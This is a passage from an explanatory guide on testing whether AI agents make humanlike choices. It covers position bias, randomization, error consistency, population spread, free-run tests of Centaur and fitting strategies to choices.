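Gemma produced a more dangerous case when Foster turned its reasoning off. With the prize multiplied by four and a base of $100, nothing in the design forces an even split, but Gemma chose Top in exactly 50% of its pooled replies, which is the equilibrium value. It had chosen Top in every reply when Top came first and in none when Top came second. Counterbalancing the order is still good practice because it keeps a position bias from shifting the average, but it also hides the bias from anyone who looks only at the average.

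Models that looked alike as Row differed greatly as Column. Nemotron mostly picked the first-listed option again and stayed near 47%, while Gemini never chose Left. Gemini's choices as Column also contradicted its prediction as Row. As Row, it predicted that Column would pick Left often enough to make Top worthwhile, but as Column, it predicted that Row would go for the big prize and so chose Right. Row would do better with Bottom against Right.

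Haiku's choices as Column varied because its arguments varied from one reply to the next, although its 16.7% looks like a slightly imperfect attempt at the equilibrium mix. Foster read 20 of its replies in this role, from games with the prize multiplied by four or eight. In all of them, Haiku computed an equilibrium, though not always correctly, and then argued for a single option. When it chose Right, the reason was usually that Right had the larger equilibrium probability. When it chose Left, it had broken the tie between the options by looking at the two players' joint earnings.

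Some of Gemini's play may also draw on memory. When the prize was multiplied by four and the base was $100, Gemini named Goeree or Holt in 42% of its replies as Row, in the visible answer or in the provider's summary of its reasoning. The other five models almost never did.

### Randomizing on request

A model might fail to randomize because it picks the wrong probabilities or because it can't carry out the ones it picks. To find out which, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told the models to choose one letter with a given probability, such as 1/3, and the other letter otherwise. When the two probabilities were unequal, the reasoning models almost always chose the likelier letter. Gemma and Qwen did so in all 3,840 of their replies, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960. People tend to make the opposite error in experiments where one option pays off more often, spreading their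 choices roughly in proportion to the odds even when they would earn more by always picking the better option.

Showing the models their earlier choices improved the average, but the models then switched letters too often. Told to mix equally over ten decisions, five of the six models chose the named letter 49% to 55% of the time. These five switched letters on 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, compared with 50% for a fair coin. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would produce about 12 such sequences in 48. People also switch too often when they try to invent random sequences, so some excess is humanlike, but an opponent could predict most of these choices from the one before.

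With the randomizer, all six models matched the stated probabilities about as closely as chance allows, and the average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. In the game, the models had to decide whether to use the randomizer, and their results differed. Haiku used it in nearly every decision, and its share of Top with the large prize fell from 95% to 55%. Gemma used it in 98% of its decisions when the prize was doubled but in only 7% when the prize was larger, and it went on choosing Top 99% of the time.

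So Haiku and Gemma had look-alike policies as Row until the tool was available. The tool also moved Haiku away from the human figure of 96%, but nobody has given people the same tool in this game, and some might well use it. Foster cites an experiment in which 29% of people paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin choose between two lotteries for them.

This matters in practice to a firm that lets a model bargain or set prices. Foster fitted an opponent to half of each model's replies and tested it on the other half. Without the randomizer, the opponent earned 16% to 56% more than it would in equilibrium. With the randomizer, it earned 4% to 14% more against four of the models, and its gain against Haiku and Luna was too small to detect.

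The size of the base prize shouldn't matter, since it multiplies every payoff equally, and a tenfold increase never moved a model's average share by more than 4.4 points. But when Gemma answered without reasoning as Column, with the special prize at eight times the base, it chose Left 21% of the time at $10, 40% at $100 and 25% at $1,000. An evaluator who ran only the $100 game would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Gemma. Each *condition effect*, the change in choices when the experimenter changes one feature of the task, is therefore worth checking as well as the average over conditions.

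### Agreement beyond chance

If the agent and a person have faced the same items, an evaluator can also check whether they make the same choice on each item. Some agreement will occur by chance. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) corrected for this when they compared image-recognition networks with people. Their measure, *error consistency*, is based on whether two agents get the same items wrong.

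If the agents' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and they answer independently, the expected agreement is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If c_obs is the agreement actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

This is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists have long used to compare two people's ratings. It is 0 when the agents agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

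Suppose two agents are each right on 80 trials in 100, and they agree on 70. By chance alone they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, so κ = (0.70 − 0.68) / 0.32, which is about 0.06. Each agent made 20 mistakes, and they shared only 5 of them, compared with the 4 expected by chance. If they had agreed on 90 trials, they would have shared 15 mistakes, and κ would be 0.69.

For choices with no right answer, an evaluator can apply kappa to the choices themselves. Ruth and Tom score 0 in the store whose list order is unrelated to value, because they agree only as often as chance predicts. They score 1 in the store that sorts by value for money, although Tom still buys whatever comes first. Geirhos and colleagues similarly argue that two agents that use the same strategy should make similar errors, but that similar errors don't prove the strategies are the same.

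On pictures of one object with the surface texture of another, people's error consistency with one another averaged 0.331. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored 0.068 with people. CORnet-S, which was designed to resemble the visual system of primates, scored 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so its errors were much more like ResNet-50's than like people's. For newer vision models, *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistency with people of 0.15 to 0.45.

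Differences in accuracy can lower κ. Suppose one agent is right 95% of the time and the other 60%. Even if the weaker agent misses everything the stronger one misses, they agree on only 65% of trials, against 59% expected by chance, so κ can't exceed 0.15. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low human–network consistency in the earlier work to such differences. An evaluator should choose items on which the agent and people do about equally well, or at least calculate the highest κ they could have reached.

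The score is also noisier than researchers used to assume. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, estimated its margin of error by repeatedly resampling the trials. With 400 trials, the 95% interval is about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 trials for each agent and an accuracy of around 75%, since agents that are nearly always right make too few errors to compare. In the worked case above, an estimate of 0.06 would have an interval from roughly 0 to 0.13 even with 1,000 trials, so luck alone could just about explain it.

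Klein and colleagues reanalyzed a well-known comparison of 52 vision models with people. The gap between people and models remained, but the ranking of the models was much less certain, and every model's interval overlapped with its neighbors'. An evaluator can probably trust a large difference between an agent and people on this measure, but should be cautious about calling one model more humanlike than another.

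Klein and colleagues also point out that, for two equally accurate agents, a kappa (κ) of 0.06 is what you'd get if one copied the other on 6% of trials and answered independently on the rest. The best benchmark for an agent's κ with people is the κ between people, and an agent that matches it has done as well as anyone could reasonably ask.

### Variation across people

Some researchers build a "digital twin" of a particular person by giving a model information about that person and asking it to answer as he or she would. *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study that found these twins do not yet replicate the views of the individuals they are meant to represent.

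Twins can fail in this way and still match the population. Suppose 60 of 100 people say yes to a question, and so do 60 of their 100 twins, so the two sets of answers are equally varied. If the twins' answers are unrelated to their own people's answers, only about 52 of the pairs will agree. If every twin said yes, 60 pairs would agree. So a researcher who picks twins by their rate of agreement may favor twins whose answers vary less. Kappa avoids this because it is 0 in both cases.

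Other researchers only need the variety in people's choices. An economist simulating how households respond to a tax cut has to include those who save the money as well as those who spend it. Language models' answers tend to cluster around the most common human answer. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared eight language models with ten decision models, a new kind of system that reads a question and a list of options and directly returns a probability for each option.

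They used one measure for typical answers and another for spread. The first is a win rate. Draw one answer from the model and one from a person, and count a win for the model if its answer is the more common one among people. The main measure of spread is how far you would have to shift the model's answers, on average, to turn their distribution into the human one. The two can disagree completely. If 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, three simple agents would score as follows:

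| Agent | Win rate (higher is better) | Distance from people (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Flips a coin | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chooses A 60% of the time, as people do | 0.24 | 0 |

The agent that always chooses A makes the typical choice more often than people do, but it shows none of their variety. The coin flip uses no information about people, yet its spread is close to theirs.

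Saxena and colleagues found both effects in real data. In a set of classic economic games, every language model had a higher win rate than the four leading decision models, and several had a higher win rate than people. The decision models were closer to the human spread in 79 of 80 comparisons, but an even spread over all possible answers came nearly as close. Saxena and colleagues tested each decision model with two answer formats. In five of the eight cases the decision model did better than the even spread, by at most 2.4% of the range of answers, and in the other three it did worse. The decision models' advantage over language models in these games may be due more to the narrow spread of the language models' answers than to the decision models capturing how people differ.

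The decision models did better in a survey that asked American households what they would do if their income rose or fell by 10%. The four leading decision models came clearly closer to the human distribution than an even spread of answers would, and they matched the typical answer about as well as language models did. Most of the language models were further from the human distribution than an even spread, even though the researchers had given each model the age, income and other details of 1,000 real respondents.

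The third comparison used a field experiment in which applicants for a call center job chose between a standard office schedule and an alternative, such as working from home, at different wages. As the pay gap changed, the share of people choosing each job shifted gradually. The decision models' probabilities also shifted gradually, but the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other. The human shares leave out the estimated 25% to 30% of applicants who seemed to be inattentive and choosing at random. Nearly all the models showed very little of this inattention, so they would represent the full group of applicants poorly.

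This smooth curve raises the problem of the ten learners again. Perhaps each applicant has a definite price for working from home, and the curve is smooth because their prices differ. A decision model can reproduce the curve without giving anyone a definite price, because it only needs to give each applicant the right chance of choosing to work from home, such as 50% for a particular pair of jobs. If a simulation offered that pair to every worker twice, workers with a definite price would choose the same job both times. Independent draws from the model would differ half the time, so the simulated workers would change jobs far too often. Drawing one random number for each simulated worker and reusing it for every choice would give each of them a fixed price while keeping the curve.

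### Which checks to run first

It makes sense to start with the checks that need only the agent's own answers, because they take little work and a bad result can make the comparison with people pointless. How much more checking is needed depends on the claim. For example, a firm forecasting total sales in an unchanged store needs little beyond the third check.

1. Split the agent's choices by the order, labels and wording of the prompt. If its choices follow the position of an option, correct for that before comparing it with anyone.
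2. Give the agent the same prompt many times and see how much its answers vary. If it can see its earlier choices, look for patterns such as constant switching.
3. Compare the agent with people in each condition separately, and compare the size of each condition effect as well as its direction. Published averages are often enough for this.
4. Compare the spread of answers. Include an agent that always gives the most common answer and one that spreads its answers evenly, to see whether the model beats them both.
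5. Measure agreement on individual items, with about 1,000 trials and an interval around the result, and compare it with the agreement between people.
6. Examine each person's record separately, to see whether people learn suddenly or mix several strategies and whether the agent does the same. This takes the most human data, because each person has to complete many trials, but a claim about how people decide can't do without it.

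## Let the agent make its own choices

There are two ways to test an agent on a sequence of choices. In *next-choice prediction*, the agent sees a person's earlier choices and their outcomes and predicts the person's next choice. The person's real choice then goes into the record, whatever the agent predicted. In a *free run* (also called a generative, open-loop or autonomous test), the agent's own choices and their outcomes go into the record instead. An agent can predict well and still fail in a free run, because a person's record already reflects what that person has learned.

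### A rule that only repeats

Suppose Ruth plays two slot machines, A and B, 100 times in all. For the first 50 plays A pays out 80% of the time and B 20%. Then the odds swap without warning. Ruth moves to B soon after the swap, but otherwise she mostly stays where she is, and over the whole session she repeats her last choice on 85% of trials. A forecaster who knows only this gives an 85% chance to whichever machine she played last. The forecaster's NLL is

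−(0.85 × ln 0.85 + 0.15 × ln 0.15) = 0.42

compared with 0.69 for guessing. That is a good score for a rule that takes no account of rewards. When Ruth moves to B the rule is wrong once, and on the next trial it predicts B because B is now her last choice.

When the rule makes its own choices, it starts on a random machine and switches about once every seven plays, whether it is winning or losing. Averaged over many runs, it plays A half the time both before and after the swap, and it wins 50% of its plays. A player who picked the better machine on 80% of plays would win 68% of them. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin made this argument in 2017 to persuade psychologists to require that a model of behavior produce the behavior as well as predict it.

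An agent that gave exactly the right probability to each choice after every possible history would produce humanlike sequences when run freely, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of each choice given everything before it. But real predictors are wrong after some histories, and an average score can hide the errors that matter.

Suppose that on five trials just after the swap, Ruth has a 60% chance of switching and a forecaster gives it only 15%. The forecaster's expected NLL on those trials is 1.20, compared with a best possible value of 0.67. Averaged over 100 trials, the mistake adds less than 0.03 to the score. But at those rates Ruth would take about two trials to leave the losing machine, while an agent running freely on the forecaster's probabilities would take about seven.

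In a free run, an agent can also produce histories that few people do. An agent that repeats its choices slightly too often soon builds up long streaks. In human records, a long streak usually means that the machine is paying or the player is stubborn, so it makes sense to predict another repeat. The agent's own streak may have started by chance, but the same prediction will prolong it.

### How Centaur was tested

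In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Psych-101, a text version of the 160 experiments, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They kept Llama's parameters fixed and trained added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Each training text covers one person's session, and training rewarded Centaur only for predicting that person's next choice.

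For the main test, the researchers held back 10% of the participants in each experiment. Centaur's average NLL on their choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the fine-tuning. Cognitive models that psychologists had written for particular kinds of task averaged 0.56, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. But Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this comparison puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, but here each model used one set of parameters for everyone.

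Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from those in its training data. These are the NLL scores for three of them:

| Change from the training experiments | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket game retold with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines where the closest task had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

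The cognitive models had to use parameters fitted to the most similar training experiment, and these worked poorly with three machines. Random guessing among three options scores 1.10.

All these tests gave Centaur the person's earlier choices, and its predictions relied heavily on them. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between sooner and later rewards, the researchers also had Centaur predict each choice without seeing the others, and it then only matched the cognitive models. Other researchers found that Centaur could still predict well in some tasks after they removed its instructions. Next-choice NLL remains the usual measure, though. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), for example, uses it to compare Centaur with a reproduction and several smaller models.

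Binz and colleagues recognized that a free run is a much stronger test, and ran Centaur freely on three tasks. One was a social prediction game, where players predict others' choices in economic games. Centaur predicted people's choices correctly 64% of the time, but an artificial agent's only 35% of the time. Another was the two-step task, the game with rockets and aliens, which can distinguish players who plan ahead from those who repeat rewarded choices. Some of Centaur's runs looked like pure planning, some like pure repetition of rewarded choices, and some like a mixture, as with people. This is good evidence that Centaur doesn't simply imitate an average player.

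The last was the horizon task, in which the player chooses between two slot machines that give varying numbers of points. The experimenter dictates the first four plays of each game, which sometimes reveal more about one machine than the other. The player then gets either one free choice or six. With one choice, it makes sense to take the machine that looks better. With six, it can be worth trying the less familiar machine first, in case it turns out to be better. People do this more often in the longer games, a pattern psychologists call the horizon effect.

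Centaur earned 54.12 points per choice on average and people earned 52.78. A statistical test supported the claim that the two averages are within 3 points of each other. Centaur and people also had similar estimated information bonuses, which measure how strongly a player favors the machine they know less about.

### A simulated learner and a card-sorting test

Namazova and colleagues asked whether Centaur could stand in for human participants when researchers try out a new experiment. In their view, a stand-in doesn't have to explain anything, but it must produce the behavior the experiment is meant to study. They tested Centaur on three tasks, scoring both its predictions and the choices it made when run freely.

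The first task was a two-machine game with 80% and 20% odds that swap after trial 50. The choices that Centaur had to predict came from a simulated learner, not from people. The learner keeps an estimate V of what each machine pays, starting at 0.5. After each play, it moves the estimate for the machine it played halfway toward the result r, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

V ← V + 0.5 × (r − V)

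It then plays A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.5 × (V_A − V_B)))

If the estimates reach the true chances of winning, 0.8 and 0.2, the learner plays the better machine on about 82% of trials. After the swap, two losses in a row on A lower the estimate for A from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.2, the same as the estimate for B. The learner is then equally likely to choose either machine, and a few more results will usually make it prefer B.

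Centaur predicted this learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it made its own choices, it reversed only weakly and its runs varied a lot. In some runs, it stayed on one machine after the first few trials. In others, its share of A choices drifted between 40% and 60%, as if it were choosing at random. When Llama made its own choices, its runs looked more like the learner's.

The result shows a difference between Centaur and a formula, and people might fall somewhere between the two. The learning model in the supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* has a separate term for repeating the last choice, because people may repeat a choice regardless of its reward. Namazova and colleagues left that term out of their simpler version, so people may well reverse more slowly than their learner. But people do reverse within several trials, so a run that stays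 with the losing machine for 50 trials resembles neither people nor the formula.

Centaur predicted the simulated learner quite well in this test, which also weakens a point in its favor. Its poor forecasts of the artificial agent in the social prediction game had suggested that its skill was specific to humans.

In a second task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player matches cards by color, shape or number without being told which rule applies. After each card, the player sees "REPEAT" or "SWITCH". The rule changes from time to time, and the player has to work out the new one. Psychologists count perseveration errors, in which the player sticks with a rule after being told to switch, and set-loss errors, in which the player abandons a rule that was working.

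The human data came from 375 students. A four-parameter learning model predicted their choices better than Centaur did, and its free runs were also more humanlike. Centaur made many more errors of both kinds than people did. But Centaur had not been trained on card sorting, while Namazova and colleagues had fitted the learning model to data from 80% of these students before testing it on the rest. Centaur therefore can't yet replace participants in an unfamiliar task, but we can't conclude from this comparison that a small learning model would do better in a task for which nobody has data.

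### Two findings on the horizon task

The third task was the horizon task, which was in Centaur's training data. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a fitted learning model did. But Namazova and colleagues found no humanlike horizon effect in free runs, and no comparable rise in good choices during a game. This seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, who reported humanlike play and exploration in free runs of the same task.

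The main reason is probably that the two groups measured different things. Binz and colleagues compared average reward, which varies little in this task. In *S1CogBench*, Hou (2026) ran the task with the games from the original human study, and random play earned 50.0 points. If payouts in Binz and colleagues' version were similar, people earned less than 3 points more than a random player would. A margin of 3 points then includes random play, so the reward result is very weak evidence of how Centaur chose.

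The information bonus is harder to explain away because it measures exploration directly. But an agent could explore as much as people do overall while exploring equally in short and long games. Its average bonus would then look human even though the horizon effect was missing. Namazova and colleagues could detect this failure because they compared short and long games and tracked the share of good choices as each game went on.

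Hou's results support this reading. In games where people knew more about one machine, their first free choice was the less familiar machine 10.0 percentage points more often in long games than in short ones. Given the same histories, eight models predicted changes between −0.5 and 2.6 percentage points. One was Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur that Binz's group trained on the same data. Yet Minitaur earned about 54 points in free runs, close to what Binz and colleagues reported for both people and Centaur. A model can evidently earn a humanlike total without a humanlike horizon effect. However, Hou's human effect comes from only six people, and the models' effects come from their predictions on human records, not their free runs.

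How a researcher turns a model's probabilities into choices could also contribute. Minitaur picked the better machine 70.9% of the time when Hou sampled from its probabilities, and 84.0% of the time when Hou always took its most likely choice. Some software samples only from the most likely options, up to a combined probability of 90%. With that cutoff, an agent with a 92% probability of repeating its last choice would never switch. Namazova and colleagues describe sampling without such a cutoff, but Hou's original runs of Minitaur on this task used one.

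So both findings may be right. To find out, someone would need to run Centaur on one set of games with one sampling rule, then compute the reward, the information bonus and the horizon effect from the same runs.

### Good players and good predictors

*S1CogBench* covers 24 established tasks. Hou gave them to seven open models and to Jev, a commercial model available through an API. Four of the open models and Jev are fast decision models, which Hou calls "System One" models. They return a choice without writing any text. Hou wanted to know what such models can do before software relies on them. The other three open models are Minitaur and two general language models.

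In card sorting, the best player among the open models was one of the worst at predicting people. Hou compared the models with 75 students and with a learning model fitted to 300 others:

| | Correct in free run (%) | NLL when predicting people |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 1.386 |
| Nox, a fast decision model | 32.1 | 1.552 |
| Minitaur | 28.2 | 1.344 |
| Fitted learning model | 48.9 | 0.840 |
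| People | 50.0 | |

Nox played best of the seven but predicted people's choices worse than guessing would. Minitaur predicted them best. Overconfidence can make a forecaster score worse than guessing. A model that gives one of the four cards 60%, splits the rest evenly, and is right 30% of the time is right more often than a guesser, but its NLL is 1.56, compared with 1.39 for guessing. Overconfidence may well explain Nox's score, because Nox and Minitaur each picked the correct card 30.1% of the time when given people's histories. An evaluator can test for it by flattening all the model's probabilities by a single factor, chosen on one group of people, and scoring the result on another group.

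The ranking of players can also change with the way the models choose. When Hou made every model take its most likely option, Minitaur became the most accurate, at 34.3%. But its perseveration errors rose to 48% of trials, compared with 7% for people. An agent that stuck to one of the three rules would be right about a third of the time, so Minitaur may have come first by failing to switch rules. In another task, where the better of two options changed from time to time, taking the most likely option led Minitaur to make the same choice on all 800 trials. Its probability for that option moved between 56% and 93%, so sampling would have produced some variation.

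All seven open models did badly at card sorting. The written format doesn't explain this, because on 74 decisions taken from two people's sessions, Claude models that reason before answering got 64% to 66% right, while the open models got 19% to 43%.

The fitted learning model was the only system here that both predicted people fairly well and played about as accurately as they did. Despite its similar accuracy, it abandoned a working rule on 4.6% of trials, compared with 1.9% for people.

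Averages hid more in a memory task. People learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture, in sets of two to six pictures. Larger sets are harder to keep in mind, so accuracy falls. The models saw a person's complete history and had to give the correct key:

| | Overall accuracy (%) | Change from sets of two to sets of six (points) | Gain from first to tenth showing, sets of six (points) |
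|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.2 | −12.74 | +46.4 |
| Nox | 86.3 | −4.84 | +58.7 |
| Intern-Decision, a fast decision model | 77.8 | −11.37 | +61.5 |
| Minitaur | 49.1 | −11.34 | +11.1 |

Nox's overall accuracy was not far from people's, but it dropped less than half as much with the larger set. The smaller drop is useful if the agent keeps track of orders, but a fault if it stands in for human participants. Minitaur's drop was close to people's, yet it hardly learned from repetition, so the match on that one effect is weak evidence that it decides as people do. Intern-Decision is the closest of the three on the first two measures, but its accuracy rose more steeply than people's.

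Hou also calculated how a player with the same histories and perfect memory would do. Its accuracy was 0.9 points higher in the large sets, so the human loss comes from memory, not from the histories. Because every model worked from human histories, the table doesn't show how any of them would learn from its own mistakes, which would take a free run to test.

Hou cautions that the models differ in size, design and training data at once, so we can't tell from the results which of these caused a difference. Minitaur was also trained on data from other participants in several of the same experiments, including the horizon task, which gives it an advantage in predicting people in those experiments.

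### Planning a free run

The statistics should be fixed before the first run, because some will match by luck if there are enough to choose from. The first should measure the effect that the task was designed to produce. In a game with a reversal, this could be the share of choices that go to the new better machine in the first five trials after the swap and again in trials 15 to 19. In the horizon task, it would be the difference between short and long games in how often the agent chooses the less familiar machine. Another statistic should measure how the agent responds to single outcomes, such as how often it switches after a loss and after a win. *S1CogBench* and the Centaur studies both show that a total score is not enough. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) likewise reports that features of how people work through a task reliably distinguish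 them from current AI agents that perform equally well.

Each statistic should be compared with results from an agent that guesses, a rule that only repeats and, if one exists, a fitted learning model. In Hou's card-sorting data, guessing produced perseveration errors on 17% of trials and Llama on 29%, so guessing would look more flexible to anyone who ignored accuracy. The learning model also helps test the software, since there is a bug if a learner known to reverse its choices doesn't do so in the evaluator's simulation.

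The report should also state the sampling rule. If the agent will take its most likely option when deployed, it should be tested that way. If it is meant to stand in for a varied group of people, the test should sample from its full probabilities.

The number of runs needed depends on the statistic. The sample size is the number of runs, not trials, because trials within a run depend on one another. Suppose the share of good choices varies between runs, and between people, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 32 runs and 32 people, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the agent's average and the people's is about 7 points. With 100 of each, it is about 4. Extra runs can't make up for a small human sample. With 31 people, as in the horizon data that Namazova and colleagues used, the margin stays above 5 points however many times the agent runs.

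Detecting rare failures takes more runs than estimating averages. If an agent never gets stuck in n runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 9% after 32 runs and 3% after 100. If it gets stuck in 6 of 32 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 35%. A hundred runs is a reasonable minimum for most purposes. Binz and colleagues estimate that one free run of Centaur on a typical two-step experiment takes about 30 minutes, so 100 would take 50 hours on one machine, or less in parallel. It also helps to give each run the sequence of games or cards that one of the human participants faced, so that differences in luck aren't mistaken for differences in behavior.

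The results of prediction and free runs can then be read together:

| Prediction of people | Free run | Likely meaning | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Unlike people | The agent relies on people's records, or is wrong at the few moments that matter | Forecasting the next choice of someone whose record is available |
| Poor | Like people | The agent is overconfident, or captures the group but not individuals | Simulating a group, after checking its confidence and the spread of its choices |
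| Good | Like people | The agent's policy is close to people's in this task | Either of the above, within the tested conditions |
| Poor | Unlike people | The prompt or the sampling rule may be at fault, or the agent may be unsuitable | None until someone finds the cause |

When an agent predicts people's choices well but behaves unlike them when it makes its own, a handover can help locate the fault. The agent receives a person's record up to ten trials before the reversal, then makes its own choices. If it now reverses as people do, the fault lies in the early trials, perhaps in a chance streak from which it never recovers. If it still stays with the losing machine, it is not responding properly to rewards, and the person's record had hidden this. Repeating the handover at different points shows how much human history the agent needs, and therefore how long a customer's record must be before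 a firm will find the forecasts worth using.

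## Fit candidate decision strategies to the choices

A free run can show that an agent behaves differently from people without showing why. An agent that stays with a losing slot machine may learn slowly from its losses, repeat its choices out of habit, or ignore the payouts. To tell such explanations apart, psychologists write each one as an equation that gives the probability of every choice, then see which equation best predicts what the agent did. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes the procedure for beginners, using a game with two slot machines.

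### Write the strategies as equations

The simulated learner whose choices Centaur had to predict used one such equation. In its general form, the learner updates the value V of the machine it has just played:

V ← V + α × (r − V)

Here r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of the gap between r and V that the learner closes each time. If V is 0.8, one loss lowers it to 0.72 when α is 0.1 and to 0.4 when α is 0.5. The learner then chooses with the softmax rule:

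P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (V_A − V_B)))

Choice consistency, β, sets how strongly the values guide the choice. When β is 0, the learner picks at random, and when β is very high, it almost always takes the machine with the higher V. If the two machines have values of 0.8 and 0.2, it takes the first 82% of the time when β is 2.5 and 95% when β is 5.

Wilson and Collins set this learner against four others:

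| Strategy | Rule | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | P(A) = b | b |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeat after a win and switch after a loss, but choose at random on a share ε of plays | ε |
| Learning | The two equations above | α, β |
| Habit | K ← K + α_K × (c − K) for each machine, where c is 1 if the agent just played it and 0 if not; K replaces V in the softmax rule | α_K, β_K |
| Learning and habit | The softmax rule uses β × V + β_K × K | α, β, α_K, β_K |

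When α_K is 1 and β_K is 1.73, the habit strategy repeats the last choice on 85% of trials, without using the payouts. This is the same rule that predicted Ruth's slot machine choices well.

The rival strategies should be plausible and should account for influences that the evaluator isn't interested in. Wilson and Collins simulated learners that favored one side of the screen, then fitted the learning strategy with and without a term for that bias. The estimates of both α and β were poor without the term. Language models often favor a position or a label, so nearly every strategy fitted to their choices needs such a term.

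### Fit the parameters

Suppose an agent plays A and wins, plays A again and loses, plays B and wins, then plays B again. If both values start at 0.5, the learning strategy with α = 0.5 and β = 2.5 gives these probabilities:

| Play | V_A | V_B | Choice | Probability of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | A | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 | B | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.75 | B | 0.72 |

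Multiplying the values in the last column gives the likelihood of the whole sequence, 0.135. With α = 0.1 instead, the likelihood is 0.071, so the higher learning rate makes these choices almost twice as probable. Maximum likelihood fitting searches for the parameter values that maximize the likelihood, which are also the values that minimize the NLL.

Four plays are far too few to estimate a strategy's parameters. Even with hundreds, the search for the best fit may stop at values that are better than their neighbors but not the best overall. Wilson and Collins recommend starting the search from many random points and adding more points until the best result stops improving. Each agent needs its own fit, because parameters fitted to a whole group may not describe any agent in it.

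### Compare the strategies

A strategy with more parameters can usually fit the same choices more closely, whether or not the agent uses it. For example, a strategy with one parameter for each choice would fit perfectly but could not predict new choices. The most direct safeguard is to fit the parameters on some games and compute the NLL on others. Holding out whole games is best because each choice within a game depends on the ones before it.

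If there is too little data for that, an information criterion adds a penalty for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion is

BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L̂

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices and L̂ is the highest likelihood the strategy reached. The Akaike information criterion, AIC, uses a penalty of 2k instead. Lower is better for both. They can disagree, as in this invented case with 200 choices:

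| Strategy | Parameters | NLL | BIC | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 2 | 0.50 | 210.6 | 204 |
| Learning and habit | 4 | 0.48 | 213.2 | 200 |

BIC favors the simpler strategy here, and AIC favors the more complex one. Simulated data can show which criterion works better for a particular task, but neither is right in general.

These scores only rank the strategies on the list. If the true strategy is missing, another strategy will still rank first. This is one reason researchers now use automated search to find strategies that nobody has listed.

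### Simulate from the winner

The winning strategy should also reproduce the agent's behavior when simulated on its own with the fitted parameters. The habit strategy fails this test when the odds swap. Wilson and Collins give an example of the opposite failure, in which the winning strategy performs the task better than the agent does.

In Wilson and Collins's example, an agent sees one of three pictures and presses one of three keys. The first key is correct for two of the pictures, and the third key is correct for the other. One simulated learner ignores the pictures and learns only which key is correct most often. The other learns a separate value for each combination of picture and key. Wilson and Collins set the parameters so that both learners improved at about the same speed, then fitted the second learner's strategy to the choices of both.

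The picture-by-picture strategy predicted the learner that ignored the pictures better than it predicted the learner that used them, because the first learner was less noisy. Simulation revealed the mistake, because the strategy performed much better than the learner that ignored the pictures, even with parameters fitted to that learner.

### Check that the procedure can find the right answer

*Model recovery* is a check that the fitting procedure names the right strategy when it is given data simulated from a known one. The evaluator simulates agents that use each strategy on the list, with the same number of trials as in the real data, and runs the whole comparison on them. Suppose the results for two strategies are:

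| | Procedure names A | Procedure names B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agents that use A | 90 | 10 |
| 100 agents that use B | 40 | 60 |

The procedure identifies 90% of the agents that use A, but only 90 of the 130 agents it labels A use that strategy. An A label is therefore right 69% of the time, and a B label is right 86% of the time. These percentages depend on how common each strategy is. If only one agent in five used A, an A label would be right 36% of the time.

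Wilson and Collins found a similar pattern with their five strategies, even with 1,000 trials per agent. The procedure correctly identified every random agent, but only 54% of the agents it labeled random actually were, because noisy learners look random and BIC favors the strategy with fewer parameters. It identified only 30% of the agents that combined learning and habit, but 97% of the agents it labeled with that strategy did use it. The procedure did much better when the simulated agents were less noisy, so the simulations should use parameter values close to those fitted to the real agents.

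The same simulations can test the parameter estimates. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* (2025) simulated 200 datasets and found a correlation of 0.948 between the true and fitted learning rates. The procedure also distinguished the candidate strategies clearly. These results are close to the best such checks produce, but the checks assume that a real person uses one of the strategies on the list.

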